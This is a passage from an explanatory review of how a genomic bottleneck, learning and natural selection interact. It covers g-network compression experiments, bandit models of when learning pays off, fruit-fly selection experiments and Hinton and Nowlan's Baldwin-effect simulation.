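Shuvaev and colleagues also suggested that a small genome would help a network learn new tasks. It might act as a regulariser, which is anything that discourages a network from overfitting, or learning details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A genome with no room for such details would keep only the most useful features of the wiring, and these would make related tasks easier to learn.

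Their results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the generated networks started well ahead of random ones but then improved along the same curve, as if they had skipped the first part of training. On a set of clothing images in the same format as the digits, a network generated from the digit genome learned slightly more slowly than a random one. Yet the weights produced by that genome had looked fairly general. They resembled edge detectors, while the weights of an ordinary digit network looked more like individual digits. The researchers suspect that recognising digits was too simple a task to require general image features.

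Compression helped more when the researchers reused CIFAR-10 weights to train a network on photographs of house numbers. Starting with all the ordinary weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Starting with all the weights generated by the genome worked equally well, although the genome had roughly a hundredth as many parameters. Generated weights did better than ordinary ones when the researchers transferred only the early layers, which detect simple features, and started the rest at random. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes using generated weights and 4.8 using ordinary ones. Transferring only the last two layers of generated weights made learning slower than starting from scratch.

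So compression seems to have preserved early-layer features that were useful for both kinds of photograph. But this sped up learning only when most of the network started at random. When all the layers were available, ordinary weights worked just as well.

HalfCheetah provides better evidence for the hypothesis. Ordinary networks often scored about as well as running by moving forward in odd ways, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. After compression, the simulated animals only ran in the conventional way. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the generated networks did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. Ordinary networks took much longer to adapt, apparently because they had to unlearn their odd gaits.

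However, the ordinary networks had not gone through the repeated cycles of refitting, and those cycles could have discouraged fragile gaits even without compression. Running the same cycles with a g-network large enough to copy every weight would help separate the effect of compression from the effect of refitting.

### Simpler wiring in a modular network

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of benefit. In one task, the networks had to read a stream of ones and zeros and report whether the last n digits contained an odd or even number of ones. They had to do this for every n up to a maximum. Each time the maximum rose, they gained a new module, a group of neurons whose internal wiring was copied from the existing modules.

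The researchers compared two ways of training the connections between modules. In one, gradient descent changed each weight directly. In the other, a g-network generated each weight from the identities of the two neurons it connects and the module's number, and gradient descent changed only the g-network. With 80 neurons per module, each new module needs 6,400 connections from the previous one, so a network that can handle n = 40 has about 243,000 of these weights, whereas the g-network barely grows as modules are added.

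The generated wiring was also much simpler. Combinations of two to six basic patterns reproduced the connections across the first 30 modules with 90% accuracy, while directly trained connections needed more than 20. Hamidi and colleagues interpret this as a regularising effect. Networks with smaller modules also tolerated random changes to their weights better when the weights were generated than when they were trained directly. But the researchers added noise of the same absolute size in both cases, and the two methods produce weights on different scales, which may explain some of the difference.

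One would expect simple wiring from a small g-network that treats all the modules similarly. This result only indirectly supports the idea that a small genome helps animals adapt, because the study did not test whether a network with simpler wiring learns a new task faster. The g-networks also had a disadvantage in training, since they got stuck for a while from some random starting points before making progress.

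### Frank's case for more parameters

Frank (2026) argues in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* that evolved systems with more adjustable parts should find more general solutions. This prediction seems to conflict with the regulariser hypothesis.

His argument starts from a pattern in machine learning called double descent. As a network gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises as it begins to memorise its training data. The error peaks when the network has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, because essentially only one solution fits, and it fits all the noise too. With many more parameters, the error falls again. Many solutions then fit equally well, and training tends to find simple, smooth ones because they occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights.

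Frank applies this to the networks of genes that regulate one another. The connections between genes are the parameters, and the environments a lineage has lived through are the training data. He predicts that yeast will generalise better than bacteria, animals and plants better than single cells, and older gene circuits better than recent ones. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, so these predictions still need testing.

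The conflict with Shuvaev and colleagues depends partly on what one compares the genome with. It is tiny compared with the wiring of a human brain, but it may be large compared with the information that selection has supplied. Kimura estimated that animals have gained 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian, a sixtieth of what the human genome can hold. This comparison is rough because it uses storage capacity rather than the number of regulatory connections. Still, a genome could have more adjustable parts than its evolutionary history can determine and yet be far too small to list the synapses. In both accounts simple solutions generalise best, but Shuvaev and colleagues expect a limit on size to produce them, while Frank expects them to emerge from an excess of possibilities.

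### Whether a small genome acts as a regulariser in nature

Some research supports the idea that regularisation helps evolution. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) reports that conditions like those that reduce overfitting in machine learning also help natural selection find forms of development that work in new environments. But this does not show that a small genome is one of those conditions.

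The g-network experiments also search for a genome very differently from natural selection. In step 2 of the cycle, learned weights pass back into the artificial genome, as though children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect is similar to Darwinian evolution. This step also provides far more information than natural selection gets, which is roughly one number per life. In the digit experiment, the g-networks trained on about 120,000 weight values per cycle, or 60 million over the whole run.

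This doesn't affect the main result about compression, because a genome of 1,973 parameters can specify a network that recognises 94% of digits, however the researchers found that genome. The regulariser hypothesis is more vulnerable, because it concerns which of the possible small genomes evolution would find. A small genome might also specify an animal that slides along on its back, and natural selection could find that one first.

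Barabási and Beynon, and Hamidi and colleagues, avoid copying learned weights back into the genome by using gradient descent on the wiring rules, but natural selection has no such gradient to follow. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) select among networks without passing on learned weights and still get faster learning. However, their artificial genome lists every starting weight, so they don't test compression.

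Real genomes have plenty of unused space, so the fixed size limits used in the experiments are a poor model of what constrains them. The difficulty of maintaining useful DNA against mutation might limit them in a similar way, and the λH(G) term in the formula describes this constraint better than a fixed size does.

Compression probably acts as a regulariser in some artificial networks, with HalfCheetah the best example. It is not yet known whether it did so in the evolution of brains. The failure with clothing images suggests that any benefit would depend on how varied the ancestral tasks were.

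### The advantage of being born able

A small genome can produce good performance at birth, but selection also has to favour it. Shuvaev and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a simple model of survival:

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is the share of tasks it gets right, and α is the risk of death at each step for an animal that gets everything wrong. If α is 0.05, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 0.3% chance of dying at each step, while one that guesses among ten answers has a 4.5% chance. If neither improved, 97% of the accurate animals and 63% of the guessing ones would survive ten steps. In the simulation, the animals that guess at birth do learn, but those with innate ability still replace them within several dozen generations.

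This model does not penalise innate ability, and it keeps the right answers the same in every generation. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the model cannot explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long.

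## When learning beats a fixed response

In the survival model of Shuvaev and colleagues, animals with innate ability replace animals that have to learn. Zador makes a similar comparison without equations. He imagines two species competing for the same niche, one fully competent at birth and the other equally competent only after a month of learning. Other things being equal, the first species wins, because its members don't spend a month being bad at finding food and staying alive.

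So learning can beat a fixed response only if it has some offsetting advantage. Zador suggests that in a rapidly changing environment, an animal that learns may become better adapted than it could through innate behaviour alone. How much better adapted it must be depends on the drawbacks of learning.

One disadvantage of learning is that animals start out inexperienced. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower efficiently, and some fledglings die because they are not yet good at finding food, according to Mery. Processing and storing information also uses energy, and an animal has to grow and maintain the tissue that learns even if it never learns anything useful. The human brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and up to 50% in infants, according to Kawecki.

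### Change between lives and within one life

Learning helps with only some kinds of environmental change, though biologists often say simply that it is useful in a changing environment. *On the Evolution of Learning* points out that there is nothing to learn in an absolutely unpredictable environment, because past experience has no bearing on the future. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens therefore separated change between generations from change within a generation, and concluded that learning is useful when conditions differ from one generation to the next but stay regular within each. Zador's fruit groves fit this description because each animal is born near different groves, but the trees don't move during its life.

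Suppose food is always under either red or yellow leaves. Let p be the fraction of occasions, over many generations, when it is under red leaves, and assume p is at least a half. An animal born to look only under red leaves finds food with probability p. Let q be the probability that the food is under the same colour as last time. An animal that always looks under the colour where the food was last time finds it with probability q. Ignoring any disadvantages of learning itself, the learner does better if q is greater than p.

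If p is 0.5, the benefit of learning depends on how often the food moves. If it moves once in a life of 100 meals, q is about 0.99, and the learner does almost twice as well as the animal with the fixed habit. If it moves after every second meal, q is 0.5, and learning gains nothing. A high q doesn't always make learning better, though. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.92, the learner does worse because the fixed habit is a better guide than experience.

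### A choice between a safe option and an unknown one

This calculation leaves out the reward an agent gives up while it is learning. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) includes this loss by using a two-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. An agent makes T choices, or pulls, during its life. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives rewards that vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σl. This mean is fixed within each life but differs between lives, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp.

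A large σp means that lives differ a lot, and a large σl means that an agent needs many pulls to find out what kind of life it is in. The unknown arm is usually worse than the safe arm. If σp is 1, the unknown arm is better in only 16% of lives.

The agent pulls the unknown arm n times, estimates μ from the results, and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. The best n is the one that maximises

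−n + E[ (T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0) ]

The first term is the average loss from exploring, which is 1 per pull because μ averages −1. The second term is what the agent earns from its remaining T − n pulls. It gets μ per pull if its estimate, μ̂, is above zero, and otherwise it takes the safe arm and gets nothing. P(μ̂ > 0) is the probability, for a given μ, that the estimate is positive, and E is the average over all possible lives.

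The estimate also accounts for the fact that the unknown arm is usually bad, so the average payment over n pulls has to exceed σl²/(nσp²) before the agent chooses that arm for the rest of its life. If σp is 1 and σl is 2, for example, the average over four pulls has to exceed 1.

The problem is simplest when σl is zero, because one pull then reveals μ exactly and further exploration is pointless. An agent that makes this pull can expect a total of

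−1 + (T − 1) · E[max(μ, 0)]

since it collects μ in the lives where μ is positive and 0 in the others. An agent that never explores gets 0. Learning therefore pays once (T − 1) · E[max(μ, 0)] exceeds 1. For a normal distribution, E[max(μ, 0)] equals σp φ(1/σp) − Φ(−1/σp), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it.

| σp | Lives in which the unknown arm is better | E[max(μ, 0)] | Break-even lifetime |
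|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 3.5 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 13 pulls |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 pulls |

These break-even lifetimes are calculated from Lange and Sprekeler's model and are not reported in their paper. Reducing σp from 1 to 0.5 makes the required lifetime 18 times longer, because lives with a good unknown arm become much rarer and the arm's average value in those lives falls from 0.53 to 0.19 per pull.

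The only loss from learning here comes from inexperience. If brain tissue also reduces a learner's total payoff by a fixed amount c, the condition becomes (T − 1) · E[max(μ, 0)] > 1 + c. With σp at 1, setting c equal to the loss from one bad pull raises the break-even lifetime from 13 pulls to 25.

### Behaviour that takes too long to learn

Noisy payments make a much larger difference. Keep σp at 1 but let σl be 2, so that a single payment reveals little about μ. The same formula then gives a break-even lifetime of about 163 pulls, with four of them spent exploring. (This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the agent in the model commits to n in advance. An agent that could give up after a terrible first pull would break even sooner.)

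Consider a life of 100 pulls under these conditions. An agent born knowing its own μ would earn 8.3 on average, by using the unknown arm in the 16% of lives where it is better. An agent that has to learn μ by exploring loses on average, however many exploratory pulls it makes. Four such pulls, for example, lose 4 on average and add only about 2.4 in later reward. This agent's best policy is therefore never to try the unknown arm.

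People usually expect a behaviour to be innate when the same response suits nearly every member of the species. Lange and Sprekeler add a second case, in which adapting the behaviour to the individual's circumstances would help, but learning to do so would take too long for the animal to use the result. The benefit of learning depends on how many chances remain to use the lesson, so a long-lived animal may still do better with a fixed response to a problem it rarely meets.

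In the bandit, though, the innate response is only a compromise, because the agent avoids the unknown arm and is wrong to do so in 16% of lives. The model does not explain how an elaborate innate skill evolves. The argument for making a skill innate is strongest where no compromise is necessary, as is probably true of the oldfield mouse's escape tunnel. A second exit is useful wherever snakes hunt, and a mouse that had to learn this from snake attacks might not survive long enough to do so.

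### Networks trained over many lives

Lange and Sprekeler also tested whether neural networks would arrive at these strategies through training. Their networks could carry information forward from one pull to the next in their activity. At each step, a network received its previous choice, the resulting payment and the time. Reinforcement learning adjusted its weights over 30,000 lives, each with a new μ. The weights did not change in response to payments within a life, so any learning there had to happen in the network's activity. (AI researchers call this kind of training meta-learning.)

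The researchers then counted how often each trained network tried the unknown arm in lives where the safe arm was better. The results matched the theory well. Networks trained where σl was small relative to σp explored before settling on an arm, while those trained where σl was relatively large always took the safe arm. The boundary between the two behaviours was sharp, and longer lives shifted it so that learning became worthwhile on harder problems.

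The formula shows why the boundary is sharp. In the example with σp at 1 and σl at 2, the best number of exploratory pulls jumps from zero to four when the lifetime passes 163 pulls. A single exploratory pull gives so little information that it lowers the expected total reward unless the lifetime is at least about 500 pulls. In lifetimes between these two lengths, exploring once is therefore worse than either not exploring or exploring four times.

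Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points close to the boundary, where learning was slightly the better strategy, and chance decided the outcome. Some networks never touched the unknown arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies. The researchers attribute this to the two strategies being separate peaks in expected reward, so training that climbs in small steps can stop at the lower one. Natural selection may get stuck in the same way, although most real animals descend from ancestors that could already learn something, so they don't face a choice between exploring and never exploring.

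In a second task, agents searched a maze for three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of eleven. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward, those trained for longer lives searched for the medium one, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the largest. Agents did worse when tested with a lifetime very different from the one they had trained on. How well a learning strategy works therefore depends partly on how long the learner has.

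### Many problems in one life

In Stephens's argument and in the bandit, lives differ from one another. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, show that selection can favor learning even without such differences. In their model, every generation faces the same large set of challenges, but an individual meets only a few at a time, in one block after another. It can remember m responses. Some are innate and permanent, and the rest are ones it has learned recently and will forget if it does not need them again soon.

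Suppose there are 1,000 challenges, the animal has room for ten responses, and each long-lasting block contains five challenges. If all ten responses are innate, they cover 1% of the challenges the animal meets. If all ten are learned, then once the animal has settled into a block, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that it has met the current challenge within its last ten encounters. Learning can therefore handle far more challenges, even if learned responses are much less accurate than innate ones.

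This result assumes that innate and learned responses compete for the same limited space. The limit could come from the size of the brain, or from the difficulty of evolving and maintaining a thousand separate responses. A shortage of DNA seems an unlikely cause, since so much of the DNA in genomes is idle. Learning still needs some stability, because if the blocks changed at every step, the animal would hardly ever meet a challenge it remembered.

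### Breeding flies that learn

In a fruit-fly experiment published in 2002, Mery and Kawecki created the pattern of change that Stephens had described. The better fruit for egg-laying switched every generation but stayed the same for the nine hours in which a fly could learn about it and use what it had learned. All the populations descended from about 2,000 flies caught in Basel, and each had about 150 adults per generation.

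The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Mery estimates that by generation 23, improved learning gave the selected flies a 15% advantage over the controls in geometric mean fitness. Given the flies' mild inborn preference for orange, an advantage of that size means that learning shifted about seven in every hundred eggs to the right fruit.

The evidence favours better learning over two other explanations, that the selected flies had become more sensitive to quinine or better at detecting the fruit. Flies had avoided quinine almost completely from the first generation, laying less than 2% of their eggs on the jelly that contained it. The controls also reached the same level of avoidance as the selected flies after 315 minutes of training, so quinine was equally effective for both groups once they had enough experience of it. Both groups also responded alike when Mery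 offered them increasingly diluted juice.

To benefit, a fly had to remember the bitter fruit for only about six hours, but Kawecki reports that the selected flies also had better memory 24 hours after repeated training with an odour and violent shaking. Most other attempts to breed flies that learn better have also worked, including one that selected for avoiding an odour paired with electric shock. He mentions one exception, in which selecting for avoiding an odour paired with mechanical shock did not improve learning.

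Switching every generation is only one pattern of change. Dunlap-Lehtilä, working with Stephens, separately varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how fixed the best action was (*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, 2009). These roughly correspond to q and p in the leaf example. Whether learning evolved over 30 generations depended on the combination of the two. This is better evidence for the theory than a result from a single regime that favours learning, because the same species evolved in either direction depending on the pattern of change.

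Such experiments are valuable because the alternative is to compare living species, and biologists often cannot reconstruct those species' past environments. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, add that models differ markedly in what they mean by change. So a biologist who finds that a species from a variable habitat learns well may not have tested any particular model.

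### Learning some associations more easily than others

Selection can also affect what an animal learns most readily. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet-tasting drink if illness followed it, but not if an electric shock to the feet followed it. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* notes that rats also have trouble connecting illness with a light or a sound. Psychologists call this prepared learning. An obvious explanation is that in nature the taste of food is a much better clue to what made a rat ill than a noise is, but we can't test this by rerunning the evolution of rats.

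Dunlap and Stephens tested the idea in flies, in work published in 2014. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations. Dunlap-Lehtilä's dissertation describes the design as full factorial, meaning that it included every combination of the chosen reliability levels for the two kinds of cue. After 40 generations, flies learned better about odour than about colour if odour had been reliable for their population, and better about colour if colour had been.

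In the earlier example, each type of cue has its own q, and selection had favoured flies that learned more readily from the type with the higher q. The flies still had to learn for themselves which odour or colour to avoid. How often a cue is available also matters, and Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, include it with reliability among the conditions for prepared learning.

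This specialisation is compatible with the result from Mery and Kawecki's flies, whose improved learning carried over to new fruits and even to shaking, because the two experiments rewarded different things. Mery and Kawecki alternated the bitter fruit, so a fly had nothing to gain from learning more readily about orange than about pineapple, whereas Dunlap and Stephens made one sense more reliable than another. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition* reports that Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, so further work on those flies will have to start again.

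### What better learning cost the flies

If wild flies had the genetic variation to become much better learners within a few dozen generations, it is puzzling that they had not already done so. One answer is that better learning does a wild fly more harm than good, and Mery and Kawecki looked for such harm in their selected populations.

In an experiment published in 2003, they measured how well the larvae competed for food. They put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, and counted the red-eyed and white-eyed flies that reached adulthood. They tested five selected and five control populations at generation 37, with three amounts of yeast as food.

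With 125 mg of yeast, larvae from the selected and control populations survived equally well. With 50 mg or 25 mg, the selected larvae did clearly worse. Kawecki reports that they made up about 55% of the survivors when competing against a white-eyed strain, while control larvae made up about 80%. The white-eyed strain is probably a weak competitor, so only just beating it is a poor performance.

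Inbreeding could have weakened the selected flies, so the researchers crossed the selected populations with one another, and did the same with the controls. If inbreeding was the problem, crossing should have restored some of the larvae's vigour, but it made no difference. Most likely, some of the gene variants that improve learning also make larvae worse at coping with scarce food. This harms the larvae before they can use their better learning as adults.

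Mery found a separate drawback to using the ability. Some flies had to learn something every day, while others lived under the same conditions with nothing to learn. From around day 12, the selected flies that kept learning laid fewer eggs than the selected flies that didn't. Control flies showed no such decline, so stress from the training procedure is unlikely to explain it.

The selected flies also aged faster. Lifespans were 15% shorter than controls' in females and 10% shorter in males. This may hardly matter in the wild, where few flies grow old. But other populations that had evolved slower ageing were poor learners, which helped establish that the trade-off was real. The trade-off with food also ran in both directions, since flies that had evolved to develop on very poor food learned worse than their controls.

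On plentiful food, though, the selected flies grew as large as the controls, took no longer to develop, and were as fertile when young. Two other experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitic wasps.

If learning ability has drawbacks, populations should lose some of it when it stops being useful. Male fruit flies normally fight off rivals and choose among females, many of which are not receptive. Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced males into monogamy for a few dozen generations, and males in these populations became worse at learning (The New York Times, 2014). In an earlier experiment, researchers kept males and females together for two weeks in every generation. After 21 generations, these males were better at learning to recognise unreceptive females than males from populations where the sexes met for only 18 hours. Both results are consistent with selection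 favouring learning only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though the decline under monogamy could also have other causes.

### Learning when the right answer never changes

Given these drawbacks, a fixed response should beat learning whenever the same choice is best in every generation. In that situation, the flies did not do what most of the theory predicts.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, ran four selection regimes and a control, starting with eight populations in each. They always bred from eggs laid on orange in two of the regimes and from eggs laid on pineapple in the other two. In one regime of each pair, the wrong fruit contained quinine for the first three hours, which gave the flies something to learn from. The other used no quinine, so flies could succeed only through an inborn preference.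 The experiment ran for 47 generations, although an insecticide accident at generation 27 destroyed 14 of the 39 remaining populations.

Learning evolved in both regimes that allowed it. The pineapple populations responded to training by generation 23, and the orange populations by generation 46. Populations that never had quinine to learn from showed no detectable response to training in either generation.

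The algebra from the alternating experiment helps explain this. There, s was the share of eggs that learning moved onto the good fruit, and b was an inborn preference for orange. If orange is good in every generation, a fly lays ½ + s + b of its eggs on the good fruit. The inborn preference now helps too, but more learning helps just as much as an equal increase in that preference, until the total gets close to 1. The biologist Daniel Papaj had predicted something like this in a 1994 model, in which constant selection on a choice also favours better learning as long as the inborn preference falls short of the best one.

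In the flies it fell a long way short. The original population laid 42% of its eggs on pineapple. After 46 generations of selection for pineapple without any opportunity to learn, the surviving populations laid 41–43% there when untrained. Theories that expect a fixed response to win in a constant environment usually take for granted that evolution can produce the right one. (The pineapple populations that could learn had evolved a somewhat stronger inborn preference, an example of learning changing the course of evolution.)

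Laboratory conditions may also have favoured learning. The experimenters raised larvae at a low density on standard food, and good learners had competed poorly only when food was scarce. The flies may therefore have avoided much of the disadvantage that theorists expect learning to carry. Repeating the experiment with hungry larvae would test the prediction more fairly.

The pineapple populations responded more strongly when trained to avoid pineapple than when trained to avoid orange, which remains hard to explain. For generations they had encountered quinine only in orange jelly, so if selection prepares animals to learn the associations that mattered to their ancestors, they should have been especially good at learning to avoid orange. Mery and Kawecki suggest that flies may find it difficult to lay more than about 60% of their eggs on pineapple, which would leave little room for training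 against orange to show an effect. Alternatively, the flies may have learned to avoid orange but quickly unlearned it when they found no quinine in the fresh orange jelly. That would fit the effect being weaker after three hours, but it doesn't explain why they would unlearn this association faster than the one with pineapple.

In Papaj's model, learning has an advantage in a constant environment only until the inborn preference reaches its optimal strength. But after nearly 50 generations the flies were still far from that point, and their choices had stopped changing much. If they lack the genetic variation for a stronger preference, learning could remain useful indefinitely, even though the best choice never changes.

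## How learning changes the course of evolution

If a behaviour is useful in every generation, an animal born with it avoids the trouble of learning it. In 1896 the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn independently proposed how a learned behaviour could become innate over many generations without offspring inheriting what their parents had learned.

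### Baldwin's proposal

In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), Baldwin imagines animals that hold objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Some of them discover how to press the thumb against the fingers, and this grip is so useful that only the young animals that can learn or imitate it survive. Their descendants keep learning the grip, and any inborn variation that makes it easier gives its carrier a further advantage. Because learning keeps the animals alive in the meantime, Baldwin argues, "the species has all the time necessary to perfect the variations required" for an instinct.

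Baldwin stressed that this did not require acquired characteristics to be inherited, the theory associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The genes for the instinct still arise by chance, and learning affects only which of them spread. In *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, the psychologist James McKeen Cattell objected that Baldwin had therefore found no new factor, only chance variation and natural selection. Cattell was right about the mechanism, but learning can still change which genes natural selection favours.

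Baldwin's idea has two stages. First, learning makes a genotype (an individual's set of gene variants) viable when it would otherwise fail. Later, gene variants that produce the same behaviour with less learning may replace those that require more. Many authors call the whole sequence the Baldwin effect, a name that dates from 1953. The name is clearer when used for any influence of learning on which genes are selected, because the second stage has its own name, genetic assimilation, coined by the biologist Conrad Waddington.

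There is little evidence for the second stage in animals. Waddington bred fruit flies in which a trait that first appeared in response to an environmental stimulus later appeared without it. But Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, notes that the traits did not help the flies cope with the stimulus, and that Waddington admitted chance might explain some of the results. The traits were also changes in bodily development, not learned habits. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, found no clear empirical evidence for the Baldwin effect. The best hint may be the pineapple-selected flies that evolved a somewhat stronger inborn preference when they could also learn. Most of the argument has therefore been about computer models.

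### One good network among a million

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes the best-known model. Each simulated organism has 20 genes, each of which controls one possible connection in a small neural network. A gene has three variants: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible wirings is useful. It makes no difference which one, so later authors assume that it has all 20 connections, which makes 1 always right and 0 always wrong.

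Learning consists of guessing. On each trial an organism sets all its switches at random, and it stops if it hits on the good network. Two replications supply details that the original text leaves out, Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, and Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each can make up to 1,000 trials. An organism that succeeds on trial i has fitness

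F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

An organism born with the good network has a fitness of 20, one that finds it on trial 500 has 10.5, and one that never finds it has 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each offspring combines pieces of two parents' chromosomes. There is no mutation. A parent passes on a ? as a ?, whatever setting it found for that switch.

In the first generation, each gene is 1 with probability 0.25, 0 with probability 0.25 and ? with probability 0.5. A single 0 makes success impossible, so an organism has a chance only if none of its 20 genes is 0. The probability of that is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so about three organisms in the population of 1,000 have a chance.

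Most of these three will fail too. In a genotype without any 0s, two-thirds of the genes are ?s on average, or about 13 of the 20, and 13 switches have 8,192 possible settings. Averaged over the possible numbers of ?s, such an organism has roughly an 18% chance of finding the good network within 1,000 trials. The first generation should therefore contain about 0.56 successful organisms, and more than half of all starting populations will contain none. (Belew estimated about two. His calculation assumes ten ?s per organism, which is the average for all genotypes but too low for those without a 0.)

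Even this is much better than searching without learning. If every gene were a fixed 1 or 0 with equal probability, a population of 1,000 would produce the good network about once in 1,000 generations. The organism that had it would then have to mate with one with about ten wrong genes, and most of the offspring would lose the network. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

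With learning, evolution moves quickly after the first real success. In Harvey's runs, organisms with a fitness close to 20 typically appeared between generations 5 and 15. Within ten generations of the first one, at least half of the population's genes usually descended from it, and the 0s soon disappeared.

### Turning a spike into a slope

Without learning, fitness in this model is a spike. One genotype scores 20 and all the others score 1, so an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. Learning gives value to a partial set of the right genes that would otherwise be useless, as Houghton (2024) puts it in *Cooperation as well as learning*. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of organisms that have some ?s and no 0s, and from his figures one can work out the advantage of replacing one more ? with a 1:

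| Number of ?s | Expected fitness | Gain from replacing one ? with a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.57 | 35% |
| 12 | 3.14 | 58% |
| 10 | 7.87 | 48% |
| 8 | 15.23 | 15% |
| 6 | 18.78 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 19.70 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 19.92 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 19.96 | 0.2% |

An organism with 12 ?s benefits greatly if one of them becomes a 1, because it then has half as many settings to search. Selection can therefore move towards the good genotype one gene at a time. But replacing a ? brings little benefit when few remain. An organism with a single ? needs two guesses on average, which reduces its fitness by only 0.038 out of 20.

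Hinton and Nowlan attributed the ?s that remained in their population to this weak selection. Harvey argues that it is only part of the explanation. The first very successful organism has some ?s by chance, and these spread along with its good genes, an effect geneticists call hitch-hiking. Genetic drift can then eliminate the remaining 1s at a position, and they can't return because the model has no mutation. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one position had a ? in every organism by generation 500, and between 6% and 20% of all genes were still ?s.

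Drift matters more in small populations. Harvey compares selection with drift using 2sN, where s is a gene variant's relative advantage and N is the number of organisms. For the last ?, 2sN is 3.8, low enough for chance to matter a lot. In a population of 100,000 it would be 380, and drift would rarely eliminate an advantageous variant once it had become common. The lasting ?s are therefore partly a result of a small population without mutation, and they don't show that animals must always keep some learning in an otherwise innate skill.

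### Whether the learned network became innate

A population that has lost its 0s but kept its ?s has completed only Baldwin's first stage. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, point out that the original simulation and many replications had shown only this stage. They ran the model many times until every organism had the same genes. With learning, 16.7% of runs ended with all 20 genes set to 1, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, they estimated the probability of this outcome at about 9 in 100 million.

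The difference is real, but the comparison puts the populations without learning at a disadvantage. Half their genes still started as ?s, which were useless without learning, so only a quarter of their genes started out right. If each ? had instead been a fixed 1 or 0, chosen at random, half the genes would have started out right, and the curve that Fontanari and Santos fitted to their results then gives a success rate of about 14%, close to the 16.7% with learning. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari had already shown that a population without learning can solve the problem from such a start, contrary to what Hinton and Nowlan reported.

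The model shows that learning can produce good behaviour much sooner. The learners were doing well within 50 generations, while non-learners would need about 1,000 to produce even one good network. That speed could save a species from extinction, and it is the benefit Baldwin emphasised. However, the model doesn't clearly show that learning makes an innate solution more likely.

Fontanari and Santos also found that making learning easier could reduce the chance of an innate solution. The best limit for 20 genes was about 256 trials per life, well below the original 1,000. Hardly any organism could learn with very few trials, but when there were many, organisms with a few ?s did almost as well as those with none, so selection only weakly favoured the innate solution.

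### What the model takes for granted

An organism in the model stops guessing when it finds the good network, so it must be able to recognise success. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability has to evolve before learning can guide evolution. They suggest that some now-innate properties may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to achieve through behaviour. An animal could plausibly recognise success that brings food or relief from pain, but it is harder to see how it could recognise that its wiring was right if the benefit appeared only years later.

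The landscape is also deliberately extreme. Most real adaptations probably have useful intermediate forms, which give selection a slope to climb without learning. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the Baldwin effect is of little interest to biologists who think evolution's search spaces are well structured even without learning. They add that evolution's success doesn't prove those biologists right, because learning may be part of what gives the spaces their structure.

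The model's use of random guessing, on the other hand, understates how much learning can help. Guessing would be hopeless with 40 switches, which have about a trillion possible settings. A learner that could tell when it was getting closer to the right setting would do far better, and would make a larger range of genotypes viable.

A less obvious assumption is that each connection has its own gene, so whenever an organism can learn to close a switch, a mutation from ? to 1 can make that setting innate. Mayley generalises this into a condition for genetic assimilation that he calls neighbourhood correlation, which requires genotypes that produce similar behaviour to be genetically close as well. Real genomes may not satisfy this condition, because they influence the brain through development. A rat might learn a route by changing a few synapses, while a genome might need hundreds of mutations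 to build the same synapses, most of them useless or harmful on their own. Selection would then be unable to make knowledge of the route innate, even if learning it were slow and dangerous.

### When learning hides genetic differences

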